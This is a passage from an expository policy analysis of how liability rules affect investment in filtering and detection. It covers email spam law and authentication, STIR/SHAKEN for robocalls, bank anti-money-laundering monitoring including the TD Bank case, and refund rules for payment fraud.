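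The Ninth Circuit extended the protection to security software in *Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc* (2009). Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed a program that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's software classified the program as adware and blocked it. Zango complained that users who tried to override the block met repeated warnings or could not install the program at all, and it blamed security software like Kaspersky's for a loss of customers in 2007. It sued Kaspersky for interfering with its contracts, among other things.

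The court held that Kaspersky was immune because it supplied the means to filter material it considered objectionable. The judges did not decide whether a software supplier must also act in good faith, since Zango had raised the point too late. They added that a customer who found Kaspersky too strict could buy another product. Sunbelt, a rival security company that had supported Kaspersky in court, welcomed the decision in a post on the Sunbelt Blog, *Zango v. Kaspersky*.

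Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried that the reasoning could let a browser company, for instance, secretly remove its competitors from search results and claim immunity. Competition would not correct this, because users who do not know about a block have no reason to switch. Ten years later, the Ninth Circuit acted on part of his concern in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes, a rival seller of security software, blocked its programs to win business. The court held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a company blocks for anticompetitive reasons.

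Courts have protected email filters as well. In 2008, a federal judge in Illinois rejected a suit by the marketing company e360Insight against the internet provider Comcast, which had blocked its messages. The judge held that a provider may block an email in good faith even if the email complies with CAN-SPAM.

Section 230(c)(2) probably did more for filtering than the duty on senders, because it lowered the cost of false positives to the firm that filters. In the model, that cost can decide which tool a firm buys. A strictly liable firm buys the stronger tool B, which also blocks lawful uses, unless the affected customers can make it bear their loss. Immunity removes that threat, even where the weaker tool would be better for society. An email provider with immunity has to worry only about false positives its own customers notice.

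The evidence for this effect is indirect. Goldman's *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)* describes the provision as seldom litigated, which could mean that it discouraged lawsuits or that few senders would have sued anyway. CAN-SPAM may have helped filters a little, because marketers who identify themselves are easier to sort from spammers. It also expressly left providers' blocking policies alone. But providers would have needed some filter under almost any rule, and their own costs seem to explain the spending better than either statute does.

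### The do-not-email registry

CAN-SPAM required the FTC to plan a national registry of people who did not want marketing email. The agency consulted more than 80 people, demanded information from seven internet providers that together served over half the consumer email market, and hired three computer scientists. The FTC (2004) told Congress in June that a registry would not reduce spam and might increase it.

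The agency had considered three designs for a registry. A list of individual addresses would give spammers a directory of working ones. A list of whole domains, such as all the addresses at a company, would have no effect on spam. The third design would have sent all unsolicited marketing through an independent forwarding service, which the agency thought could severely damage email. The agency could not enforce any of the three because it could not tell who had sent a message. The report concluded that "without effective authentication of email, any registry is doomed to fail."

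The FTC then hosted an industry summit with the National Institute of Standards and Technology on 9 and 10 November 2004, instead of imposing a standard. The summit covered systems that let a receiving server check whether a message came from the domain it named. The FTC expected such systems to improve filters and help investigators find spammers.

### How email authentication spread

Email now relies on three main checks, all of which use the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains.

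- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) checks where a message came from. The owner of a domain publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server compares the sending server with that list. It looks at a return address that most readers never see, and the check often fails when someone forwards the message.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiver verifies it with a public key from the directory. A valid signature shows that the domain signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.
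- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks the address that the reader sees. Its domain has to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can ask receivers to reject or quarantine messages that fail, and can receive reports about them.

None of these checks shows whether a message is spam, because a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate every message from it. But authentication gives the domain a reputation that a filter can use, and makes it much harder for a spammer to exploit a bank's reputation.

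American law did little to spread these checks among private senders. The main government order, issued by the Department of Homeland Security in 2017, required federal agencies to use DMARC on their own domains. The large email providers had more influence. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three checks. Google defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer email service in 2025. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024.

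The providers' rules are stricter than the statute in some respects. Google gives bulk senders two days to process an opt-out, compared with ten business days under CAN-SPAM. Providers can also enforce their rules more easily, since they can refuse a message without finding the sender or proving anything in court. Section 230(c)(2) protects them from liability for doing so, and Gmail's size makes a refusal damaging to the sender. However, the market took almost twenty years after the summit to reach this point, and a law might have done so sooner.

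### Robocalls and the TRACED Act

Callers can forge phone numbers much as spammers forge addresses. For automated calls, or robocalls, Congress put a duty on the carriers through the TRACED Act of 2019, which required "the speedy implementation" of STIR/SHAKEN, a caller authentication system. Olivia Trusty, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, dates the carriers' deployment to roughly the past five years (*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026).

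The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out the procedure for authenticating calls. The carrier that puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed record containing its own name, the caller's number and an attestation, which is a grade for how much the carrier knows about the caller. The recipient's carrier verifies the record with a public key and can consider the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as likely spam. Only approved carriers can obtain the certificates needed for signing, and they have to renew them periodically.

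The grades are useful to the receiving carrier. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives the share of robocalls at each grade, based on data from hundreds of carriers that use the company's products.

| Attestation | What the signing carrier vouches for | Robocalls among these calls |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has a right to use the number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number | 3.8% |
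| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 7.8% |

In the same month, more than six years after Congress passed the act, 54.8% of calls in TransNexus' sample arrived with a signature. That was the highest share the company had recorded, up from 38.0% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

Large carriers have been well ahead of small ones. In 2023, 85% of traffic between the largest carriers carried a signature, but only 17% of calls from them to smaller carriers arrived with one, according to the GSMA (2024), the mobile operators' trade body. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, reports that the leading carriers have made progress but that gaps in compliance persist across the industry. Old equipment causes much of the problem. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology, and *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that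 an older network anywhere along the route strips out the signature. The FCC has proposed giving the owners of older networks two years to upgrade or adopt another form of authentication.

Robocalls have declined only modestly. YouMail counted just over 4.25 billion in June 2026 (*U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June*, 2026), compared with a monthly average of about 4.9 billion in 2019. Many robocalls are lawful reminders and alerts, but Daut (2026) reports in *YouMail launches National Spam Reporting Center* that scams and telemarketing make up nearly half. In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* counts 906,622 informal complaints to the FCC from 2020 to 2024 and calls this a significant decrease. These figures cannot isolate the effect of STIR/SHAKEN, because regulators tightened other rules and carriers improved their call-screening software over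 the same years. People who fell for a scam call lost an average of $3,973 in the first half of 2026, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026).

### Why the duty on carriers has achieved less

The carrier that signs a call pays to do so, but the recipient and the recipient's carrier get most of the benefit. A small carrier may even earn much of its income from robocallers. Email providers had no such conflict of interest over incoming spam, since it bothered their own customers. The conflict is a good reason to impose a duty on the carriers where calls originate, but it also suggests that some of them will do as little as they can.

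The duty created a market for call-signing services. The Federal Register describes "hosted SHAKEN" services, in which an outside company signs calls for a carrier. But a carrier can buy such a service without learning more about its customers. TransNexus found that 71% of signed calls carried the top grade, A, among the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic. When the FCC asked how well the system worked, five of the commenters covered in TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* complained of improper A grades, and eight blamed older networks.

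To prevent this, the FCC requires the carrier itself to choose the grade and sign with its own certificate, even if it hires a vendor. Carriers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies passing calls to them are not sending large volumes of illegal ones. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to define what a carrier must know before it gives each grade, and to set specific requirements for checking those companies. The second proposal could matter more, because specific requirements would give a large carrier a clearer reason to cut off a small one that keeps sending it scam calls.

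If a phone carrier refused every unsigned call, as Gmail does with unsigned email, it would block nearly half of all calls, including some from hospitals and schools. FCC rules also require special care with emergency calls. In 2020 the FCC created a safe harbour for carriers that block wanted calls by mistake, provided they use reasonable screening methods that take caller authentication into account. This resembles section 230(c)(2), except that carriers must use authentication data to qualify, which encourages them to invest in screening tools that use it.

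The FCC has started to exclude some companies altogether. The *2025 STIGA Public Report* (STI-GA, 2026), from the industry body that governs STIR/SHAKEN, attributes both the removal and the addition of many authorised carriers in 2025 to FCC enforcement and other orders. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, to prevent both scam calls and espionage.

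## Money laundering: a duty on banks to monitor and report

American banks must monitor their customers for signs of money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from, and report those they suspect to the government. This is a heavier duty than phone carriers have over robocalls. It comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has extended several times. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces the act together with bank regulators.

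A bank that neglects this duty owes penalties to the government. Unlike some newer rules on payment fraud, the act does not make the bank repay the victims of the crimes behind the money. The amount a bank expects to pay therefore depends on how often and how heavily the authorities punish poor monitoring, and only loosely on the harm those crimes caused.

### What the act requires

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), a settlement with Bank of America, sets out the main duties. A bank has to know who its customer is, what the account is for and what activity to expect. For a company account, it also has to identify the people who own or control the company. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) reports that in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, so banks' own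 inquiries probably matter more now.

The bank then monitors the account. It must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of at least $5,000 that look suspicious, for example because the money seems to come from crime or the customer has no apparent lawful reason to move it. It generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts. It must also file a separate currency report on cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious. The bank also needs a compliance officer, staff training and independent tests of its anti-money-laundering programme.

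The duty to report covers transactions that a bank "has reason to suspect" as well as those it does suspect. FinCEN's penalties for wilful violations also cover reckless disregard and wilful blindness. On paper, then, a bank does not protect itself from liability by refusing to look for suspicious transactions.

Federal law forbids a bank to tell customers about the reports it files and protects it from lawsuits over them, much as section 230(c)(2) protects email filters. A bank loses little beyond the cost of the paperwork if it reports an innocent customer, but it may face a penalty if it misses a launderer, so the law encourages banks to report when in doubt.

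### From transactions to alerts to reports

The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as part of its guilty plea in October 2024, describes how a typical monitoring system works. Software checks transactions against a set of rules with thresholds, called scenarios. One scenario might flag a business that deposits more than a certain amount of cash in five days, and another might flag money that leaves an account soon after it arrives. A transaction that meets a scenario's conditions produces an alert. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or passes it on for investigation, which may end in a report to FinCEN.

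Banks need to test the thresholds regularly. A bank can sample transactions just below a threshold, and if it would have reported many of them, the threshold is too high. But a lower threshold produces more alerts, and most alerts don't lead to a report. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, covers 19 banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017. They filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

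Machine-learning systems estimate a probability instead of applying fixed thresholds. In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) trained a model on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. The data included ordinary transactions, alerts that analysts had closed, and cases that the bank had reported to the authorities. The model used the background and past behaviour of the sender and receiver to estimate the probability that each new transaction should be reported. It outperformed the bank's existing approach. Leaving the closed alerts out of the training data, which is common practice, could make the results worse.

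Such a model learns to predict what the bank would report, which may differ from actual money laundering, since banks seldom find out what became of a report. If analysts file reports mainly to protect the bank, the model will learn to flag the same kinds of transactions. Like scenarios, the model also needs upkeep. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Domeniconi and colleagues, 2019) tested several models on about 200,000 Bitcoin transactions, and all of them performed badly after a dark-web market suddenly closed.

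A bank may also fear buying a better tool, because if the new model finds launderers whom the old scenarios missed, a regulator might conclude that the bank had been breaking the law for years. In December 2018, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce this fear in a joint statement. They promised not to assume that a bank's existing processes were deficient just because an AI system had found more suspicious activity, and not to criticise a bank merely because a pilot project had failed.

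### What banks buy, and what it costs

Banks usually buy monitoring software from specialists such as NICE Actimize, Oracle and SAS, and then choose the scenarios and thresholds themselves. A bank can therefore buy a capable product and make little use of it.

Screening software compares the names of customers and payees with lists of people and organisations under sanctions. Sanctions law is separate from the Bank Secrecy Act and closer to strict liability, because a bank can owe a civil penalty for a prohibited payment made by honest mistake. In October 2026, Bank of America agreed to pay $11.6m over 475 apparent violations. Poorly calibrated alerts and out-of-date watchlists caused some of them, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). Strict liability gives banks good reason to flag even loose matches, which harms customers who share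 a name with someone on a list.

Blockchain tracing became a business after FinCEN announced in 2013 that the act applies to companies that exchange cryptocurrency. Bitcoin's public ledger lists addresses but not names. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) showed how to link addresses to their owners. If several addresses fund the same payment, one person probably controls them all, so the researchers could group addresses into clusters. They then traded with known businesses to learn which clusters belonged to whom. Companies such as Chainalysis and Elliptic sell access to much larger collections of identified clusters. Cryptocurrency exchanges have a strong reason to buy it, since the largest of them, Binance, agreed to a settlement of roughly $4bn in 2023 (Wiseman and Amiri, 2026, *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine*).

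The best cost figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks and found that their direct costs of complying with the act in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21m. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. On average, identity checks and reporting made up more than half of the total.

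Figures for whole industries are less reliable. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, put the annual cost of financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61bn in a study it commissioned in 2024. Much of that money pays for staff, so the figure doesn't measure the size of the software market. The Bank Policy Institute's 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work. Researchers have measured more directly how a compliance rule affected technology spending by American brokers.

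### Crying wolf

Heavier fines should make banks report more, but they can also leave the authorities knowing less, as *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows. The paper models a bank that monitors transactions and reports some of them to a government agency, which uses the reports to choose what to investigate. The bank is never sure which transactions are money laundering, and a report cannot convey everything it knows. The agency cannot verify afterwards how suspicious a transaction looked at the time, so it can only fine the bank for failing to report something that turned out to be laundering. If the fine is low, the bank doesn't report, and if it is very high, the bank reports even transactions it hardly suspects.

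Suppose a bank has 10,000 unusual transactions. It thinks 100 of them each have a 20% chance of being laundering, 900 each have a 2% chance and 9,000 each have a 0.2% chance. A report costs $500 to file, and the authorities discover 5% of the laundering that the bank fails to report. The bank therefore reports a transaction if the chance that it is laundering, times 5% of the fine, is more than $500. Investigators have time for 100 cases and cannot tell strong reports from weak ones.

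| Fine per missed case | Reports filed | Laundering cases reported | Laundering cases among the 100 investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $1m | 1,000 | 38 | About 4 |
| $10m | 10,000 | 56 | Fewer than 1 |

As the fine rises, banks report more of the laundering, but investigators catch less of it. The highest fine also eliminates demand for detection tools, because a bank that will report all 10,000 transactions has no reason to pay for software that sorts them.

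Takáts recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, with a fine of $1m, a fee of $4,500 would lead the bank to report only its 100 strongest cases again. As evidence for the model, he notes that American banks filed many more reports as fines increased, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This pattern is suggestive, but prosecutors' priorities may also have changed after the attacks of September 2001.

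Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. At the median bank in the Bank Policy Institute's study, about 4% of reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. That figure may understate how often reports are used, because banks don't hear from investigators who read a report without contacting them. Banks also have an interest in showing that the work is wasteful. For its 2020 study, GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that about 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both figures could easily be right, since most investigators may find some reports useful even if nobody opens most of them. GAO later found that law enforcement had accessed only about 5% of the currency reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

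The reports are also stored in a searchable database, so an investigator who already has a name can find an old report that nobody read when it arrived. Weak reports therefore do less damage than the model implies, but they still make it harder to notice a launderer nobody is looking for yet.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had the opposite problem. From 2014 until late 2022 it added no new scenarios to its monitoring system and removed at least nine. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the system did not check 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3tn. These included most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that handles most American payrolls and direct debits. Much of this money was presumably legitimate, but the bank had no systematic way to tell.

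Some of TD's monitoring could hardly have worked, and some was switched off. When TD added the payment app Zelle to its system in 2020, it used two scenarios designed for wire transfers. They flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but TD limited personal Zelle payments to $10,000 in 30 days. In about 2011, the bank switched off its scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off for more than a decade. One of them would have produced about 161 alerts on a single account where a laundering network deposited $122m in cash.

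TD's senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26%. Reviewing alerts accounts for much of the cost of monitoring, and almost all of the few changes TD made to its monitoring scenarios reduced the number of alerts. Fewer alerts meant lower costs and also less evidence, because an alert that the bank ignores becomes evidence, like the output of a recording tool.

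The same thing happened to warnings from staff. Branch employees repeatedly reported a customer known as David, who moved about $474m through the bank and gave its employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The understaffed team that handled these warnings told several branches to stop reporting his network.

Independent testing, by contrast, worked roughly as the act intends. Internal auditors and outside consultants found serious faults in the monitoring system, and so did the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In 2015 the OCC told TD to improve its monitoring of high-risk customers. TD told the OCC in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing new monitoring scenarios for these customers, but it never introduced any. The authorities knew enough to act years before they imposed a serious penalty.

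TD agreed to pay $1.8bn in the criminal case, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. FinCEN assessed a further $1.3bn and appointed a monitor for four years. Wiseman and Amiri put the whole settlement at about $3bn. The OCC also capped the assets of TD's American banks, which limits their growth.

Nobody has published how much TD saved through the cuts. Spread over the roughly ten years of violations, the $3bn in penalties comes to $300m a year, so in hindsight the cuts lost TD money unless they saved more than that, which they probably didn't. TD told investors to expect about $500m of spending on repairs and controls in the United States in 2025, but that included the cost of fixing past failures.

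The trade-off would have looked different in 2014, because TD's previous penalty, in 2013, was $37.5m. A manager who expected one such penalty every ten years would have put the cost at $3.75m a year, which doesn't buy much monitoring at a bank with over ten million customers. Even a manager who saw a one-in-ten chance of a $3bn penalty over the decade would have put the cost at only $30m a year. The two executives who ran the programme also had a personal motive to limit spending, since both used their self-assessments to praise their own ability to keep costs flat.

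Other firms have also treated a modest penalty as tolerable. The broker UBS Financial Services paid $14.5m in 2018, partly for weak automated monitoring of foreign currency wires, and promised to fix the problem soon. According to FinCEN, it did not, and more than 50,000 wires worth over $10bn went without proper monitoring. FinCEN fined it $125m in August 2026. Two months later Bank of America agreed to pay $1.2bn, partly because its system had not properly monitored trillions of dollars in transactions.

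These firms were caught, so their cases don't show how common such neglect is, but they do suggest how a rarely enforced duty affects investment. A regulator can easily see whether a bank owns a monitoring system, but it is much harder to see whether the bank keeps it up to date. Banks will therefore buy a system even when enforcement is quite weak, but will maintain it only if they expect to pay penalties for neglecting it.

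### FinCEN's 2026 proposal

On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed to judge banks' programmes by their effectiveness rather than by technical compliance. The comment period ended on 9 June, and the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. FinCEN's rule was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. If FinCEN adopts the rule as drafted, it will take effect 12 months after the final version is published, according to K2 Integrity (2026).

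FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) distinguishes "establishing" a programme (designing it) from "maintaining" it (carrying it out). If a bank has established a proper programme, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a significant or systemic failure to maintain it. Banking regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action of their own. Banks would have to devote more resources to riskier customers and could devote fewer to others.

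This is a kind of safe harbour for well-designed programmes, and its value depends on who judges the design. TD should not have qualified, because establishing a programme includes keeping it current as the bank's risks change. But parts of TD's programme looked adequate on paper, including its written policies and a qualified compliance officer. FinCEN also doesn't want examiners and auditors to substitute their own subjective judgement for a bank's reasonable choices, which could make it harder to challenge a bank that chooses to monitor too little.

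When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider how useful the bank's information had been to law enforcement. That addresses Takáts's problem more directly than counting reports does, although banks would need much better feedback to know which reports were useful. The director would also consider whether the bank used innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes this part of the proposal as an attempt to remove disincentives to adopting such tools. The proposal goes further than the 2018 statement, which only promised not to hold experiments against banks. Without the condition about effectiveness, a bank could earn leniency by buying an impressive product and neglecting it, as TD neglected its scenarios.

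Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) doubts that the rule would greatly change how banks design their programmes or spend their money, because the basic obligations stay the same. The rule may have a larger effect on enforcement. Fewer actions over trivial paperwork would free money for better detection, but neglected software can take years to become a systemic failure, and banks would face less threat of enforcement in the meantime. Appel's *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards, and two other bodies concluded that the United States was falling short in combating money laundering. FATF (2026) based that assessment on conditions at the time of a visit in March, a month before FinCEN published its proposal.

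## Payment fraud: what happens when banks must repay victims

In many countries, the rules on payment fraud make banks refund customers whose money is stolen, unlike the duty to report money laundering. Under these rules, a bank pays for the frauds it fails to stop and decides for itself which detection tools to buy.

### Cash machines in America and Britain

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made the best-known argument for this approach in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). He studied "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine withdrawals that customers denied making. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. In *Judd v. Citibank*, a judge had refused to accept the bank's claim that its system was infallible, because no customer could disprove it. However, a customer who is slow to report a lost card can bear $500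 or more of the loss.

When customers complained, British banks told them they must be lying, mistaken or the victims of their own relatives. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* describes a policeman who disputed six withdrawals totalling £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception, and a court convicted him, though he later won his appeal. The trial revealed that the bank changed its live software as often as twice a week and had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions.

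Anderson argued that British banks became careless because fraud cost them so little. Two men in Winchester, for example, watched customers type their PINs, picked up discarded receipts and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. A bank in New York had suffered the same fraud several years earlier. The main British bank affected stopped printing full account numbers on receipts only in 1992, after Anderson had repeated the trick on television.

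British banks nevertheless bought more security equipment. They used special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks just encrypted them in software. Anderson concluded that the hardware's real function was to impress courts when customers sued. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls still wondering years later why banks with less liability spent more. The economist Hal Varian suggested to him that the law had shielded British banks from the consequences of fraud, so they grew lazy and then suffered an epidemic of it.

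American banks bought cameras for cash machines in high-risk areas such as New York and Los Angeles. A strictly liable firm may have reason to avoid recording tools, but the burden of proof removed that reason for these banks. They lost every dispute in which they had no proof, so footage could only reduce what they paid.

The evidence for the rest of the argument is thinner. Anderson states in *Why Information Security is Hard* that American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud, but he gives no loss figures. Many of his examples come from disputes, and customers suing the banks had hired him as an expert. Later data on card fraud are mixed. Britain had the highest loss rate of the four countries the Kansas City Fed (2009) compared for 2005 to 2008, ahead of France, Australia and Spain. But Hayashi (2019) found a higher overall rate in the United States than in Britain,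 France or Australia. The Atlanta Fed's *We're Number 1, but Why* (2020) reports that the American rate for in-person payments was more than three times theirs in 2012, 2015 and 2016.

A duty to refund customers was evidently not enough to keep fraud low. One likely reason is that American banks shared the losses with merchants. According to Sullivan (2011), card issuers bore 59% of card fraud losses in 2006 and merchants bore 41%. Replacing the magnetic stripe, which is easy to copy, required both banks and merchants to invest.

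### Falcon

Banks could monitor payments without help from shops. Since 1970, federal law has limited an American credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, so issuers had good reason to catch fraud early. In the early 1990s the Californian company HNC Software started selling them Falcon, which used a neural network, a statistical model that learns patterns from examples, to detect fraud.

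HNC trained the network on past payments that banks had identified as honest or fraudulent. Falcon compared each new payment with the cardholder's usual spending and gave it a score for the risk of fraud. If someone who mostly bought groceries in Ohio suddenly bought three televisions in Miami, the score would rise sharply, and the bank could decline the payment or call the customer. Each bank chose the score at which it would act. A bank that set a low threshold stopped more fraud but also declined more honest purchases, and so lost fees and goodwill. The bank therefore bore part of the losses from false positives as well as those from missed fraud.

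Refunds also help train such a model. Customers check their statements and report fraud because they expect their money back, so the bank soon learns which payments it should have stopped. A bank that looks for money laundering rarely gets such feedback. HNC could also combine data from many banks and so learn from more frauds than any one bank had seen.

### The chip-card shift of October 2015

American card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud to get both banks and shops to adopt chips. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a thief cannot usefully copy it. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, explains the new rule, which the networks announced in 2011 and 2012. From 1 October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal had to pay for fraud if the bank had issued a chip card. If both sides had adopted chips, or neither had, the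 bank still paid. Petrol stations had about five more years to prepare.

The rule came from the networks' contracts rather than a statute, but it worked like a liability rule with a deadline. For both credit cards and ordinary debit cards, chip payments grew from less than 5% of in-person payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

The effect on fraud was much weaker. Hayashi estimated debit-card fraud rates from Federal Reserve data, separating networks such as Visa and Mastercard from those that grew out of cash-machine networks and traditionally require a PIN.

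| Fraud per $100 of in-person debit payments | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, Visa and Mastercard type | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN type | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa and Mastercard type | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN type | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents |

Counterfeiting survived partly because the new cards kept their magnetic stripes. A criminal can copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal may then read the stripe instead. A chip also does little to stop someone from using a stolen card unless the card requires a PIN. Many other countries required PINs, but Visa and Mastercard accepted signatures in the United States and stopped requiring even those in 2018.

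These figures suggest a weakness in tying liability to one device, though they cannot show how much fraud there would have been without chips. A shop that installed a chip terminal escaped liability for counterfeit cards whether or not fraud fell, so it had no financial reason to do more to stop their use.

Sullivan found that criminals in France, the Netherlands and Britain responded to chip cards by moving to weaker parts of the payment system. Fraud on remote payments, such as those made online, surged in many countries. It did not surge in the United States, according to *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025). On networks of the Visa and Mastercard type, remote debit fraud rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before the shift, and by less than two cents in the two years after it. Criminals may have had little reason to move while they could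 still use copied and stolen cards in shops, and American firms had already bought tools against online fraud. But remote debit payments on these networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, to $1.8tn, so the total amount stolen rose far more than the rate.

Merchants now bear more of the losses. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, a lobbying document that cites Federal Reserve data, puts merchants' share of debit fraud losses at 49.9% in 2023 and banks' share at 28.3%. Cardholders' losses have risen too, although their legal protection did not change over the decade to 2021. Hayashi suggests that customers may have become more negligent, or that banks may have become stricter about refunds. If banks did become stricter, they reduced their liability in a way that requires no detection tool.

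### Britain's rule on scams

The older refund rules cover payments that the customer did not authorise. They generally don't help someone tricked into sending money, for example by a fraudster posing as a builder, a lover or the bank itself. The British call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to repay most victims, and Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country required this.

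Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, sets out the terms of the reimbursement rule. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money must repay it half. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100. It may refuse to pay a customer who was not cautious enough, unless the customer's vulnerability made it harder to resist the scam. The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

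Many large banks already repaid victims under a voluntary code. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, compared with 17% for most other firms. Receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing, faced the larger change. They hold the "mule" accounts through which criminals collect the money, and can see patterns in those accounts that the victim's bank cannot.

Splitting the cost of refunds gives both banks a reason to look for scams, but a bank that stops one on its own saves only half the refund. In the monitoring model, a firm that paid for half the harm bought the weaker of two tools. A code member that used to repay its customers in full may now save less by stopping a scam than it did before the rule.

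### What banks bought, and what happened to fraud

Most of the 23 firms that supplied data improved their own monitoring of payments and customers, and 12 used outside vendors' tools. One firm outside the code described the rule as "the main driver behind the investment". The firm added machine-learning models, a way to hold risky payments, and closer checks on incoming money, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Code members more often said the rule had sped up existing plans. The regulator also began publishing each large bank's fraud record in 2023. Firms used these tables mainly to compare themselves with others and did not regard them as a main reason to invest.

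The rule also helped vendors. The founder of one fraud-technology company told Frontier Economics that pitches to investors mentioned British banks' liability. Others in the industry thought the rule had brought demand forward rather than created it. Efforts to require banks to share data in real time have stalled, partly because sharing is of little use until most banks take part.

Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses in the rule's first year were 21%, or £73m, below their 2023 level. The rule covered every firm at once, leaving no control group, so Frontier compared firms that had different fraud rates before the rule.

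| Change in fraud rate | Five firms with the highest earlier rates | Five firms with the lowest earlier rates |
|---|---|---|
| Scam money received | Down 52% to 94% | Down 23% at best |
| Scam money sent | Down 43% to 88% | Between down 36% and up 64% |

Firms with the most to lose improved the most, as expected if liability drove the change. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to look better in the next anyway, and some of these firms had weak controls they would have had to improve under any rule. The interviews make it more likely that the rule caused a good part of the fall, though the size of its effect is unknown.

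Firms spent an extra £31m to £42m a year on detection and prevention. They now repay about 65% of all scam losses, up from 54%, so a £73m fall in losses saves them roughly £47m in refunds. If the new tools caused the whole fall, those savings roughly covered their cost. Claims handling and other administration bring the total extra cost to between £44m and £56m. Subtracting this from the £73m fall in losses leaves a net benefit to society of £17m to £29m.

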